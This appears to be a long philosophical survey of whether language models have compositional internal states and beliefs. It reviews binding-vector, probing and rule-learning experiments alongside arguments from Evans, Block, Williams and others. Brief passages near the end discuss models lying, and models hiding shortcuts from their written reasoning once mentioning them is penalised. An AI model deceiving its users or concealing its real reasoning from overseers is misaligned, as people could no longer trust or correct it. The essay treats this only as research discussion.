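Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each prompt separately, or it might use a single mechanism for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, in which case Davies would call it *causally systematic* with respect to those prompts. Altering the process behind one answer about the tower should change all the answers about it if they share a mechanism, but only that answer if the network memorised each prompt separately.

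Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. A network's activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no constant feature for a shared mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar enough to lead to the same processing.

As evidence, Budding cites experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored them step by step to find which ones mattered most. This led them to certain components in the middle layers, whose weights they then edited so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to prompts with different wording. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, for example, the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

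These edits are good evidence that answers to many differently worded prompts have a common cause, but weaker evidence that the model's internal states have recombinable parts. A single state without parts, like the detector state alpha, could represent the whole fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and affect every paraphrase of it. Editing that state would be like changing one of the 100 sentences in Evans's language, in all its wordings.

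To find parts in a model's internal states, researchers would have to change several of its answers at once in a predictable way. Replacing the model's state for the Eiffel Tower with its state for the Brandenburg Gate should change its answers about the tower's location, height and architect. Replacing its state for Paris with its state for Berlin should change its answers about every sight in Paris. If both interventions worked, separately and together, the model would have something like Evans's 20 states.

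### From small worlds to binding vectors

Much of the early evidence came from *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a feature of a text from a model's activations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas probed two models, BART and T5. One set of texts, Alchemy, described the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions such as draining two units from the third. Another, TextWorld, described rooms, doors and objects in a text adventure game.

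The probe read the activations at the eight tokens that described a beaker's initial contents and predicted what that beaker would contain after the instructions. Its predictions were more accurate with these tokens than with those that described neighbouring beakers. Information about different beakers was therefore concentrated at different tokens, as one would expect if the model's internal state had a separate part for each beaker.

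A probe can find information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner therefore require that an internal representation carry information about some feature, and that altering it change the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given that feature. For example, a probe may reveal whether a model has registered a subject as singular or plural. Models also make mistakes with verb agreement when researchers erase this information, which is stronger evidence that they represent it.

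Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran tests of the second kind on the binding problem. They gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. The names and countries were paired at random, so a model could not have learned the answers in training and had to encode in its activations which person went with which country.

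Their hypothesis was that the model attaches matching tags to a person and a country that belong together. Each tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the person or the country:

- state at "Alice" = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁ and state at "France" = *g*(France) + *c*₁
- state at "Bob" = *f*(Bob) + *b*₂ and state at "Thailand" = *g*(Thailand) + *c*₂

To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his. If this is right, adding *c*₂ − *c*₁ to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's tags should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs should restore the original answers.

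Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags from 500 samples and tested these predictions on LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion weights. The table gives the proportion of answers that were correct according to the original text.

| Intervention | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
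| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave each person the other's city. Choosing at random between the two cities would have been right about half the time.

In another test, researchers replaced the state at "France" with the state at a country's name in a different text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and the usual answer for Bob. So the state for a country still has the expected effect on the answer when it is moved to another text and combined with a different person. This meets the definition of compositional internal states, at least for these texts.

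Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and the interventions worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different method. Most of their texts were short and followed fixed templates, so the results do not show how models handle long conversations.

### Reading propositions from activations

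Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the same idea in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* to read whole propositions from a model's activations. Each of their texts described two people, giving each person a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. From a text about Greg, for example, they wanted to recover LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

They built the probe in two stages. In the first, they found a direction in the model's activations for each name, country, occupation and food. For "Italy", for instance, they averaged the activations for "Italy" and subtracted the average across all countries. The probe outputs "Italy" at a token if the activation there points strongly enough in that direction, and more strongly than in any other country's direction.

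In the second stage, the probe matches each country, occupation and food with a person. To find the directions in the activations that bind these attributes to people, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two people's tags, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance, or 50 per cent. They then calculated which small changes to the activations would most improve its answers. The probe compares activations along the resulting directions and assigns Italy to the person whose tag matches best.

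They trained the probe on the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a chat model based on Llama 2, as it processed sentences built from simple templates. They then tested it on short stories that conveyed the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the probe by dividing the number of correct propositions it found by the number of propositions in its list, the true list or both. A probe that found five of six true propositions and also listed one false one would score 5/7, or about 0.71. On the stories and translations, its scores were within 10 per cent of those they obtained by asking the model.

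The probe worked on Spanish stories, so it probably did not rely on particular English words or word order. But it could find only a limited kind of structure, because the experiment had just three relations, each with its own category of things. Living somewhere was the only relation between people and countries, so matching Italy with Greg always counted as Greg living there. The probe could not have distinguished a text in which Greg lives in Italy from one in which he was born there or has just left.

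Negation raises a similar problem. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The probe for Greg and Italy recovers which concepts belong together as well as which are active, but it does not recover a component that represents living in a place, or one that represents "not".

### Results that limit the findings

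By 2025, many researchers thought that models retrieve matching items by position, pairing the first person with the first country, the second with the second, and so on. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) challenges this view by testing nine models of 2 to 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks. The positional mechanism worked well for items near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable for those in the middle.

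Two other mechanisms gave sharper signals than position did in the middle of a text, and the models used them to compensate. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France, and someone asks who lives there. A *lexical* mechanism finds Alice through France, the item paired with her, and a *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to Alice.

This complicates the comparison with Evans's speaker, who has one state for each word and one way of combining them. A positional tag can join any person to any country, whereas the lexical mechanism depends on the particular country in the question. The models can still recombine people and countries, but in several overlapping ways. Intervening on one mechanism may therefore have little effect because another compensates.

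Facts that change are harder to track. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes tests of Llama-3.1-70B on texts about seven boxes, each with up to three objects, whose contents change from sentence to sentence. The researchers trained 100 probes, one for each object, and found no consistent record in the final token's activations of what all the boxes contained. Perhaps the model stores each fact near the words that introduced it and combines the facts only when a question requires it. Its states could then still have parts, but it would lack an up-to-date map of all the boxes like the one Angus has of British cities.

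High accuracy can also be misleading in tests like this. If all seven boxes are full, each holds three of the 21 objects mentioned in the text. For any one box, a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about the other 18 objects, or 86 per cent of the time.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions another kind of evidence, in which probes decode facts about the world, such as where a city is, from a model's activations. Words that occur in similar texts have similar vectors, even in simple systems that give each word one fixed vector and never process a sentence. The researchers repeated three published analyses with fixed vectors in place of the models' activations, and closely replicated a fourth. If a probe can decode a fact from fixed vectors, decoding it from a model's activations is no evidence that the model has an inner map. Where the models did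 better than fixed vectors, the researchers also tested whether they only sorted items into the right country or century, or also got the order within each group right, as a map or timeline would.

This criticism does not apply to the experiments on Alice and Bob. The pairs were random, so the model could not have inferred where Alice lived from how often "Alice" and "France" occur together. The criticism is more serious for claims about facts that a model learned in training, such as the capital of France, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

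### Tests of new combinations

Researchers can also look for composition by testing whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar elements. Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of test. The first puts familiar words into new combinations within familiar structures, and standard transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are almost always right. The second uses new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training, and the same networks at first failed almost completely. Later research traced some of these failures to accidental features of the tests, and the networks did much better once researchers removed those features.

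In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported success with a method they called *meta-learning for compositionality*. They trained a small transformer on many miniature languages that translate invented words into sequences of colours. In one language, "dax" might mean BLUE and "fep" might mean that the preceding colour occurs three times, so that "dax fep" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. The network had to use a few examples from each language to translate new expressions. It matched the accuracy of human participants and made similar mistakes. Some readers took this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about neural networks.

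Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the training and examined what the test measured. Their transformer translated 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new expressions correctly. But of the 200 languages in the test, 178 used a combination of rule types that had occurred in training, and only one contained a new type of rule. Most questions therefore required the network to put new words into familiar patterns.

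Willkomm and colleagues then kept to word lengths and rule types that the network had been trained on, but combined the rules in longer chains. In each language, one rule (*f*) reversed the order of two elements and another (*g*) kept it. The network reproduced all the examples it had been given, including those that combined both rules. It also translated the parts of a longer expression correctly when given them separately.

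| Expression | Both parts correct, presented separately | Whole expression correct |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, then *g*, then *f* | 98.8% | 0% |
| *g*, then *f*, then *g* | 100% | 2.6% |

For the first kind of expression, about 80 per cent of the network's answers would have been correct if *f* had occurred three times. So the network seems to have fallen back on a simpler pattern.

A second experiment comes even closer to Evans's test. Willkomm and colleagues gave the network examples that together implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, but never showed "dax" by itself. The network reproduced every example correctly, but when it had to translate "dax" alone, it gave only one colour. If a single state for "dax" had caused its answers to all these expressions, the network should have translated the word alone as BLUE YELLOW.

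These networks are much smaller than modern language models and were trained only on this artificial task. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large models might have a similar weakness that the variety of their training text conceals, but their experiments did not test this. The results do show that a network can score 95 per cent on new combinations and still fail to combine rules it has mastered separately.

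### Learning rules from examples

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested general-purpose language models on a task that psychologists had designed for people. The participant saw sets of objects that differed in size, colour and shape, and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". In one round, an object might be wudsy if it was blue or small but not both, and in another, if it was the only blue object in its set. For each of the 112 rules, the participant classified about 75 objects and learned the correct answers after each set.

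Loo and colleagues compared the models with people on the last quarter of the objects, when participants had had the most chance to learn the rule. "Simple rules" here need only "and", "or" and "not", while the other rules require comparing an object with the rest of its set.

| | All rules | Simple rules | Comparative rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.835 | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.840 | 0.969 | 0.784 |
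| GPT-4 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.737 |

Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For the simple rules, its classifications agreed with its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, which they took as a sign that both came from the same representation. But by the end, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1 per cent of cases. It tended to list the objects that fitted, giving "triangle or rectangle", for example, for a rule that amounted to "not circle". For the comparative rules, it never stated an equivalent rule, even though it classified many objects correctly.

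They then trained Gemma further on people's answers. On new lists of objects, it accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers. This was better than the best existing model of the task, a program that builds hypotheses from a fixed stock of logical concepts, as in a language of thought.

The result most relevant to Evans's test came when Loo and colleagues trained the model on only 92 of the 112 rules. It predicted people's answers on the other 20 about as well as a model trained on all 112. They suggest this was possible because the new rules shared elements with the old ones. A model that had practised "circle or blue, but not both" could apply some of what it learned to "circle or not blue, but not both". When they tried two rules about the most or least common colour, which had no counterpart among the 112, the extra training made almost no difference.

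Evans would expect this pattern if the model had states for the elements of the rules. Someone who has learned the 19 sentences with *a* or F can understand the other 81, but not a sentence with an eleventh name. But the evidence is indirect, because Loo and colleagues did not look for these states inside the model. The extra training might also have taught the model general habits people have when doing this task, which would help more with similar rules than with very different ones.

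### Why correct answers are not enough

A speaker with a separate state for each of Evans's 100 sentences can pass any test made up of those sentences. No finite system could store a separate state for every sentence in a language with an unlimited number of them, but it may still succeed without composing anything. It may find a similar example from its training and change a word or two, or rely on a mixture of rough rules that happen to agree on most questions. A model that writes out its reasoning may also do part of the combining in that text rather than in its internal states.

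Willkomm and colleagues rank evidence of composition in three levels. The weakest is accuracy on a standard test. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary the structure of the questions in a controlled way. The strongest would come from recovering the rules from a network's internal states and showing that those rules account for its answers. They note that existing work of the third kind has explained particular tasks, such as applying a single rule, but not a whole grammar. They also note that an intervention can have the expected effect without revealing the mechanism the network normally uses.

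Failure is also inconclusive. People who understand subtraction still make mistakes in long calculations, and a network might have a recombinable state for each rule but lose track of the order in which to apply them. The transformer that failed on three-rule chains may have had good representations of both rules. Its answers rule out only a mechanism that reliably combines them.

### Composition by degrees and by domain

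This evidence does not support a simple yes or no for language models in general, partly because composition can be a matter of degree. In Evans's language, the name *a* appears in ten sentences. Suppose that replacing a speaker's state for *a* produced the right change for seven of them, while the other three depended on states of their own. The speaker's understanding of *a* would then be only partly compositional.

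Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts about three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (one in three), and then inserted tags from other tasks. The last column gives the resulting improvement over chance as a share of the improvement achieved with the task's own tags.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 | 100% |
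| The same facts, with all the people listed first | 0.87 | 98% |
| A task about fruits | 0.80 | 85% |
| A task about coloured shapes | 0.71 | 69% |
| A task about people's biographies | 0.47 | 25% |

A tag from a sentence about a coloured square can therefore help connect a person with a country, though not as well as a tag from the original task. A model with task-specific tags would have stayed near 33 per cent throughout, and one with a fully general method would have reached 88 per cent each time.

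A model might also have compositional states for facts it has just read, but store its general knowledge in some other way. The best evidence for composition concerns facts the model has just read, such as where Alice lives, which are in its activations. Chalmers would look in its weights for a standing belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The experiments on weights found common causes for many wordings of one fact, but this could also be true if the model had a separate, unstructured state for every fact.

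### Storing information and having beliefs

Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when it answers in accordance with it, but they say they use the word only for convenience. Evans gave a reason for such caution. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food will avoid it, and we might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with this belief could also use it to warn her family, build up immunity by taking small doses, or poison an enemy. Evans thought that a state counts as a belief only if it can serve many different purposes.

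By this standard, the states in Evans's theory of language are not beliefs, because a speaker uses her state for *a* only to understand sentences that contain it. The tags for Alice and France aren't beliefs either. They help the model connect a person with a country, but neither tag represents anything that could be true or false. The whole arrangement that makes the model treat Alice as living in Paris is a better candidate. To count as a belief for Evans, it would also have to affect what the model writes when it plans her journey to work, recommends a language course or helps her hide her address from a stalker.

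Some of the results bear on conditions that philosophers have proposed for belief. Ramsey and colleagues held that beliefs, as we ordinarily think of them, are separate states that can act independently, and they found no such states in their small network. In LLaMA-30b, Feng and Steinhardt could change the model's answers about Alice without affecting its answers about Bob. So a large network can have the separateness that the small one seemed to lack, at least for facts in a short text. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that, if inference requires structured states, findings about a model's internal states could be relevant to whether it makes inferences.

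For a superficialist like Schwitzgebel, it makes no difference whether a model binds Alice to France with a tag, a pointer or a separate state for each pair, as long as its dispositions are the same. Failures to combine rules could still matter to him, because a believer\* has to draw straightforward conclusions from what it accepts. If a model accepted that Ana works in the French capital and that the French capital is Paris, but regularly failed to conclude that she works in Paris, he would have reason to deny that it fully believed both claims, whatever its internal states were like.

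## When do outputs fail to show what a model believes?

Ned Block's conversational machine, which looks up each reply in a giant table, might give every answer a believer would give but believe nothing. Block introduced it in 1981 to show that intelligent behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. Other objections allow that a model may have beliefs but deny that its outputs reveal them. Several sets of beliefs might fit the same outputs, the answers might change from one conversation to the next, or the model might write something it does not believe. People who think belief requires compositional internal states might hope that such states would solve these problems.

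### The size of Block's table

To imitate a language model, the table would need an entry for every possible input, with the next token written beside it. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each input is 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 English words. The number of entries is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the inputs would be gibberish, but even if we left those out and allowed just ten sensible options for each token, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to handle all these inputs, so no real model is such a table.

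However, a table for a single subject can be small. There are about 200 countries, so a table with 50 ways of asking for each country's capital would have only 10,000 entries. A model could therefore have memorised its answers about capitals even though it could not have memorised everything it might write.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply to the suspicion that models only memorise. They cite a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers as on a clock face. At first it answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on new ones. With more training it learned a general method, and then it lost the memorised answers. They also cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. By applying a probe to its activations, researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares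 was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the network did just as well on games that began with it.

These networks had learned more than a list of answers. But a system can also generalise by treating similar inputs alike, so the results alone do not show that the networks' states have recombinable parts.

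### What the table lacks

Nobody could build the full table, but we can still ask whether a machine controlled by it would have beliefs. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) defends a form of interpretationism and considers a version of the machine that has the same conscious experiences as a woman called Sally, does what she does and accepts the same sentences. Because a massive table controls all of this, Williams thinks the machine would still be "as dumb as a toaster".

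If he is right, something about a believer's internal states matters. Williams once required each belief to correspond to its own inner state, which causally links experience to behaviour. The philosopher Adam Pautz objected that this requirement excludes too many believers. He imagined a twin of Sally who has the same experiences and behaviour but a connectionist network in place of inner sentences. Williams agreed that at least some such twins would have beliefs, and he withdrew the requirement.

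He now holds that the right type of interpretation depends on the type of creature. If a creature thinks in inner sentences, an interpretation assigns contents to their word-like parts. If it thinks with maps, the interpretation assigns contents to the maps. Other interpretations assign contents to whole inner states, or assign beliefs and desires directly to the whole creature at a given time. Among interpretations of the right type, the correct one is whichever makes the creature most rational, given its evidence and its dispositions to act.

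Williams argues that this still distinguishes Sally from Block's machine, because no interpretation is of the right type for both. But two interpretations of different types could attribute the same beliefs, one based on Sally's inner words and the other on the machine as a whole. So Williams has shown that the machine needs its own interpretation, but not that it would lack Sally's beliefs under the correct one.

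A more direct explanation of the table's defect is that its entries have no common causes. Changing the entry for "What is the capital of France?" has no effect on the entry for a question about where Ana will work. A machine with a single state that influenced both answers would not have this defect, even if that state, like the detector state alpha, had no parts. Compositional states would be enough to distinguish a system from Block's table, but so would the weaker condition that one state affects many answers. Someone who thinks only dispositions matter would reject even the weaker condition and say that the table believes whatever Sally believes.

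### Rival interpretations of the same outputs

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions correctly. It might believe the truth and aim to answer correctly, or it might believe the opposite on every point and aim to answer wrongly. Both interpretations predict that it will answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France.

Lewis's principle of Rationalization does not help to choose between the two interpretations, because the model's answers serve its aims on both. His principle of Charity helps, because a model that has read a lot of text about France ought to believe that Paris is the capital. Manifestation also helps, because on the second interpretation nobody could normally get the model to write what it believes. Charity allows for false beliefs. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes, Lewis thought we should attribute to someone the errors we would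 have made with the same evidence and training. For example, if a model's training text ended in 1985, we should expect it to believe that Bonn is the seat of the West German government.

The same problem arises in the equation that Smolin and Wilder use to estimate a model's degree of belief *z*. The equation depends on *z* only through β · log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), where β is a constant for each kind of decision. Since

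log((1 − *z*) / *z*) = −log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

replacing *z* with 1 − *z* and reversing the sign of every β gives exactly the same predictions. A model that is 90 per cent confident that a patient is ill then becomes one that is 10 per cent confident and makes every decision the other way round. To choose between these descriptions, an interpreter needs a further assumption, such as that a model more confident of an illness will usually report a higher probability of it.

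Williams discusses rival interpretations that change what the parts of a thought stand for without changing the conditions under which the whole thought is true. Suppose we interpret a model's representation of Paris as standing for Lyon, and vice versa. We also reinterpret its representation of being the capital of France so that it applies to either city if the other is the capital. The model's belief that Paris is the capital is now about Lyon, but it is still true if Paris is the capital. If we adjust everything else the model represents in the same way, all its beliefs will be true in the same possible worlds as before.

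If propositions are sets of worlds, this reinterpretation doesn't change which propositions the model believes. It matters only to someone who wants to know what the parts of the model's states stand for, or who thinks propositions are structured. Compositional states therefore don't remove this kind of indeterminacy. The problem can't arise for a state like alpha, because alpha has no parts to reinterpret.

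Williams's own solution is that the strange interpretation makes a thinker less reasonable. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, which is a sensible explanation of what she has seen. If we took her concept of red to stand for some bizarre property instead, her hypothesis could not explain anything. Imogen Dickie objected that colour might explain nothing in Sally's world either, because a demon might be hitting the balls at whim. Williams replied that Sally's hypothesis would then be false but would still be the best explanation of her evidence, so the ordinary interpretation would still make her more reasonable.

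### Answers that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish two questions about whether a model has a mind. One is whether it has internal representations of the world, and they think the evidence for this is quite strong. The other, which they consider open, is whether it has the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

One objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that they can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models now control robotic limbs, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They also describe experiments with games in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 tended to propose more generous splits if it had previously played the player who receives the offer.

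Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, are stronger evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, test their code and try something else when it fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a function contains a bug and wants to fix it, but Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. The agent's goal comes from the user's prompt, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour also reflects training, standing instructions and the user's requests, which may conflict.

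They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can lead to a very different answer, which makes it hard to say that the model has one set of beliefs and is pursuing one set of goals. They suggest two replies:

- **Each conversation produces a different agent.** A chatbot that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday has no single goal, but on Tuesday it plays as if it wants to win, and its beliefs and desires explain its moves.
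- **The instability is only on the surface.** The model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it does not always say what it believes.

The first reply, which attributes beliefs to the agent in each conversation, implies that those beliefs last only as long as the conversation. This barely weakens the claim that a model believes Paris is the capital of France, because each new agent starts with the same weights and gives the same answer. It matters more for opinions that depend on how the conversation begins. The second reply, that the model is lying, is easy to abuse because it could explain any inconsistency. Supporting it would require showing that a particular goal predicts which answer each user receives.

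Compositional states would not make a model's answers stable. A model with recombinable parts for Paris, Lyon and being a capital can represent either city as the capital, and it could switch from one to the other over time. An organism with unstructured detector states, by contrast, could respond with perfect stability.

### Incoherent believers

Inconsistent answers might also come from an irrational believer. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish violating norms of rationality from not being subject to them. A person with contradictory beliefs violates such a norm, but these norms don't apply to a toaster.

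Hofweber and colleagues assess whether a language model has beliefs by asking what its internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective simply because it is false. But if a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states serve their purpose when they help it predict well. Even if the model represents the world, a false but simple picture might help it predict better than a true one. Its training text also contains many contradictions, so there is no reason to expect the model to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models do not generally have beliefs.

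If human raters reward truthful answers during further training, the model's states may acquire the function of representing the truth. These states can then be beliefs, and they ought to be consistent because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that raters can reward only what they think is true. On their account, a state is a belief because of its function, and an unstructured state could have the same function.

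They also define how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. If someone asks the model whether *p* is the case, let *A* be the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let *D* be the total probability of replies that disagree. The model's degree of belief, or credence, is

credence in *p* = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose a model is asked whether *p* is true, and it gives agreement a probability of 0.6, disagreement 0.15, and evasive replies 0.25. If we leave out the evasive replies, its credence in *p* is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8. A coherent model would then have a credence of 0.2 in the negation of *p*. If the same method gives 0.4, the model violates the norm that the two credences add up to 1.

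*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact probabilistic coherence in models' representations of factual statements, but suggests that approximate coherence is enough to make talk of degrees of belief useful. It also distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability. A model might be very confident of an answer and still abandon it when the context changes, although Hofweber and colleagues expect strong beliefs to be harder to give up.

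An interpreter can put only so much incoherence down to irrationality. Davidson and Lewis hold that a system must be somewhat coherent to have beliefs at all. If a model agreed with *p* and with its negation equally often, whatever the context, we would have no reason to attribute one belief rather than the other. This could happen even if the model's internal states had recombinable parts, just as people who can combine "not" with any sentence sometimes contradict themselves.

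### When a model does not write what it acts on

Hofweber and colleagues point out that their definition captures only the beliefs a model reveals. It gives the wrong result for a model that has learned to lie, because such a model may put most of its probability on "yes" while believing the answer is no.

Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written steps mention a shortcut, such as copying an answer instead of working it out, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of their own steps, such as which searches they ran, are often misleading.

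A model's written steps are compositional because they consist of English sentences, but they may not be what produced the answer. If a model interviews job applicants and writes that it rejected someone for lack of experience, each word may have its usual meaning even though the applicant's sex made the difference. Researchers can sometimes expose this by changing only the applicant's sex and seeing whether the recommendation changes. They can also look for the model's beliefs in its internal states.

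### Four conditions for an internal belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein argue that looking for beliefs in internal states is especially attractive for language models. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose which one pays a dollar if it happens. A model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and alter every number in a model's activations and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

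Herrmann and Levinstein look for a way in which the model marks sentences internally as true or false and uses these marks to decide what to write. Such a representation is more like belief the better it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model marks mostly true sentences as true, at least on subjects where we would expect it to be right |
| Coherence | The marks are roughly consistent, do not change when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations with "and", "or" and "not" |
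| Uniformity | The model marks truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The marks influence what the model writes in the way that beliefs would |

They do not claim that all belief requires such a representation. They include uniformity partly for practical reasons. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use what they learned about one subject to find the model's beliefs about another.

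Accuracy and coherence are not enough by themselves. A model might mark the sentences that most Westerners believe, and on a list of well-known facts these would match the true ones. Coherence leaves even more possibilities open, because the sentences true in any one possible world are consistent. A set of marks that includes "Lyon is the capital of France" could be as coherent as the correct set.

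None of the four conditions requires a part that stands for Paris. Coherence requires the marks on "A", "B" and "A and B" to fit together, but a system with one unstructured state for each sentence could satisfy it. Uniformity does require the mark itself to recur, but this is a minimal kind of shared structure, like a tick beside every true statement on a numbered list. The tick shows that the list's owner accepts the statement, whether or not the statement has parts.

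### Probes for truth

Researchers first looked for such marks by training probes on the activations for true and false sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with 6,084 statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained a probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned about one subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA-30b and then negated some of the statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on the model's last layer. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

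| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated statements | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Negated statements, after further training | 52.6% | 56.7% |

For the last row, Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other subject, but this helped little. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original lists but not in general.

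Later work suggests what this feature may have been. Friedman and Duede describe research by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions in models' activations that are related to truth. One separates true from false statements generally, while the other is sensitive to whether a statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, every statement has two coordinates:

| Statement | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction |
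|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 1 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on statements without "not" cannot distinguish the two directions. It will classify negated statements correctly if it relies on the first direction and get all of them wrong if it relies on the second, while a mixture could produce accuracy near or below 50 per cent. So the failure in 2023 did not show that models had no general representation of truth. Friedman and Duede also cite Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) among the work suggesting that many of the worries about negation can be overcome.

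Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become more logically complex. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest this may be because the model first judges A and B separately, then combines the results to judge "A and B". This would be a kind of composition, but the parts would be judgements about whole sentences. The model could work this way even if its state for "Paris is the capital of France" had no parts for Paris or France.

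In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against the four conditions. They trained probes on the vectors that pass from layer to layer and on individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy but were only moderately coherent. When the researchers changed activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' behavior reliably changed, as the condition on use requires. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results for individual attention heads were particularly encouraging, and the paper concludes that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief.

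Measures of internal states can also explain why a model stands by a wrong answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models often don't take back a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to correct it. Probes showed that models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they took back as incorrect, whether or not they were. Changing this representation changed whether the model took back its answer. This suggests that a model that repeats a mistake after a user objects may still believe it, even if other outputs show that it has the information to correct it.

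### The case for studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede doubt that internal measures can settle what a model believes, partly because a probe's results depend on what researchers look for. Probes of the Othello network gave very different results when researchers classified squares as black or white than when they classified them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Similarly, a probe for truth might have found what experts believe or what seems reasonable instead.

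Their main objection is that probes do not distinguish belief from *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent but doubt it at home. What she accepts affects what she says, has to be fairly consistent and can concern any subject, so it could meet many of the conditions for belief. We tell the difference by watching her in other situations, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

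A believer may also have separate sets of beliefs that are active on different occasions, as Lewis did when he thought about the streets of Princeton. A probe used on only one kind of prompt would miss this separation.

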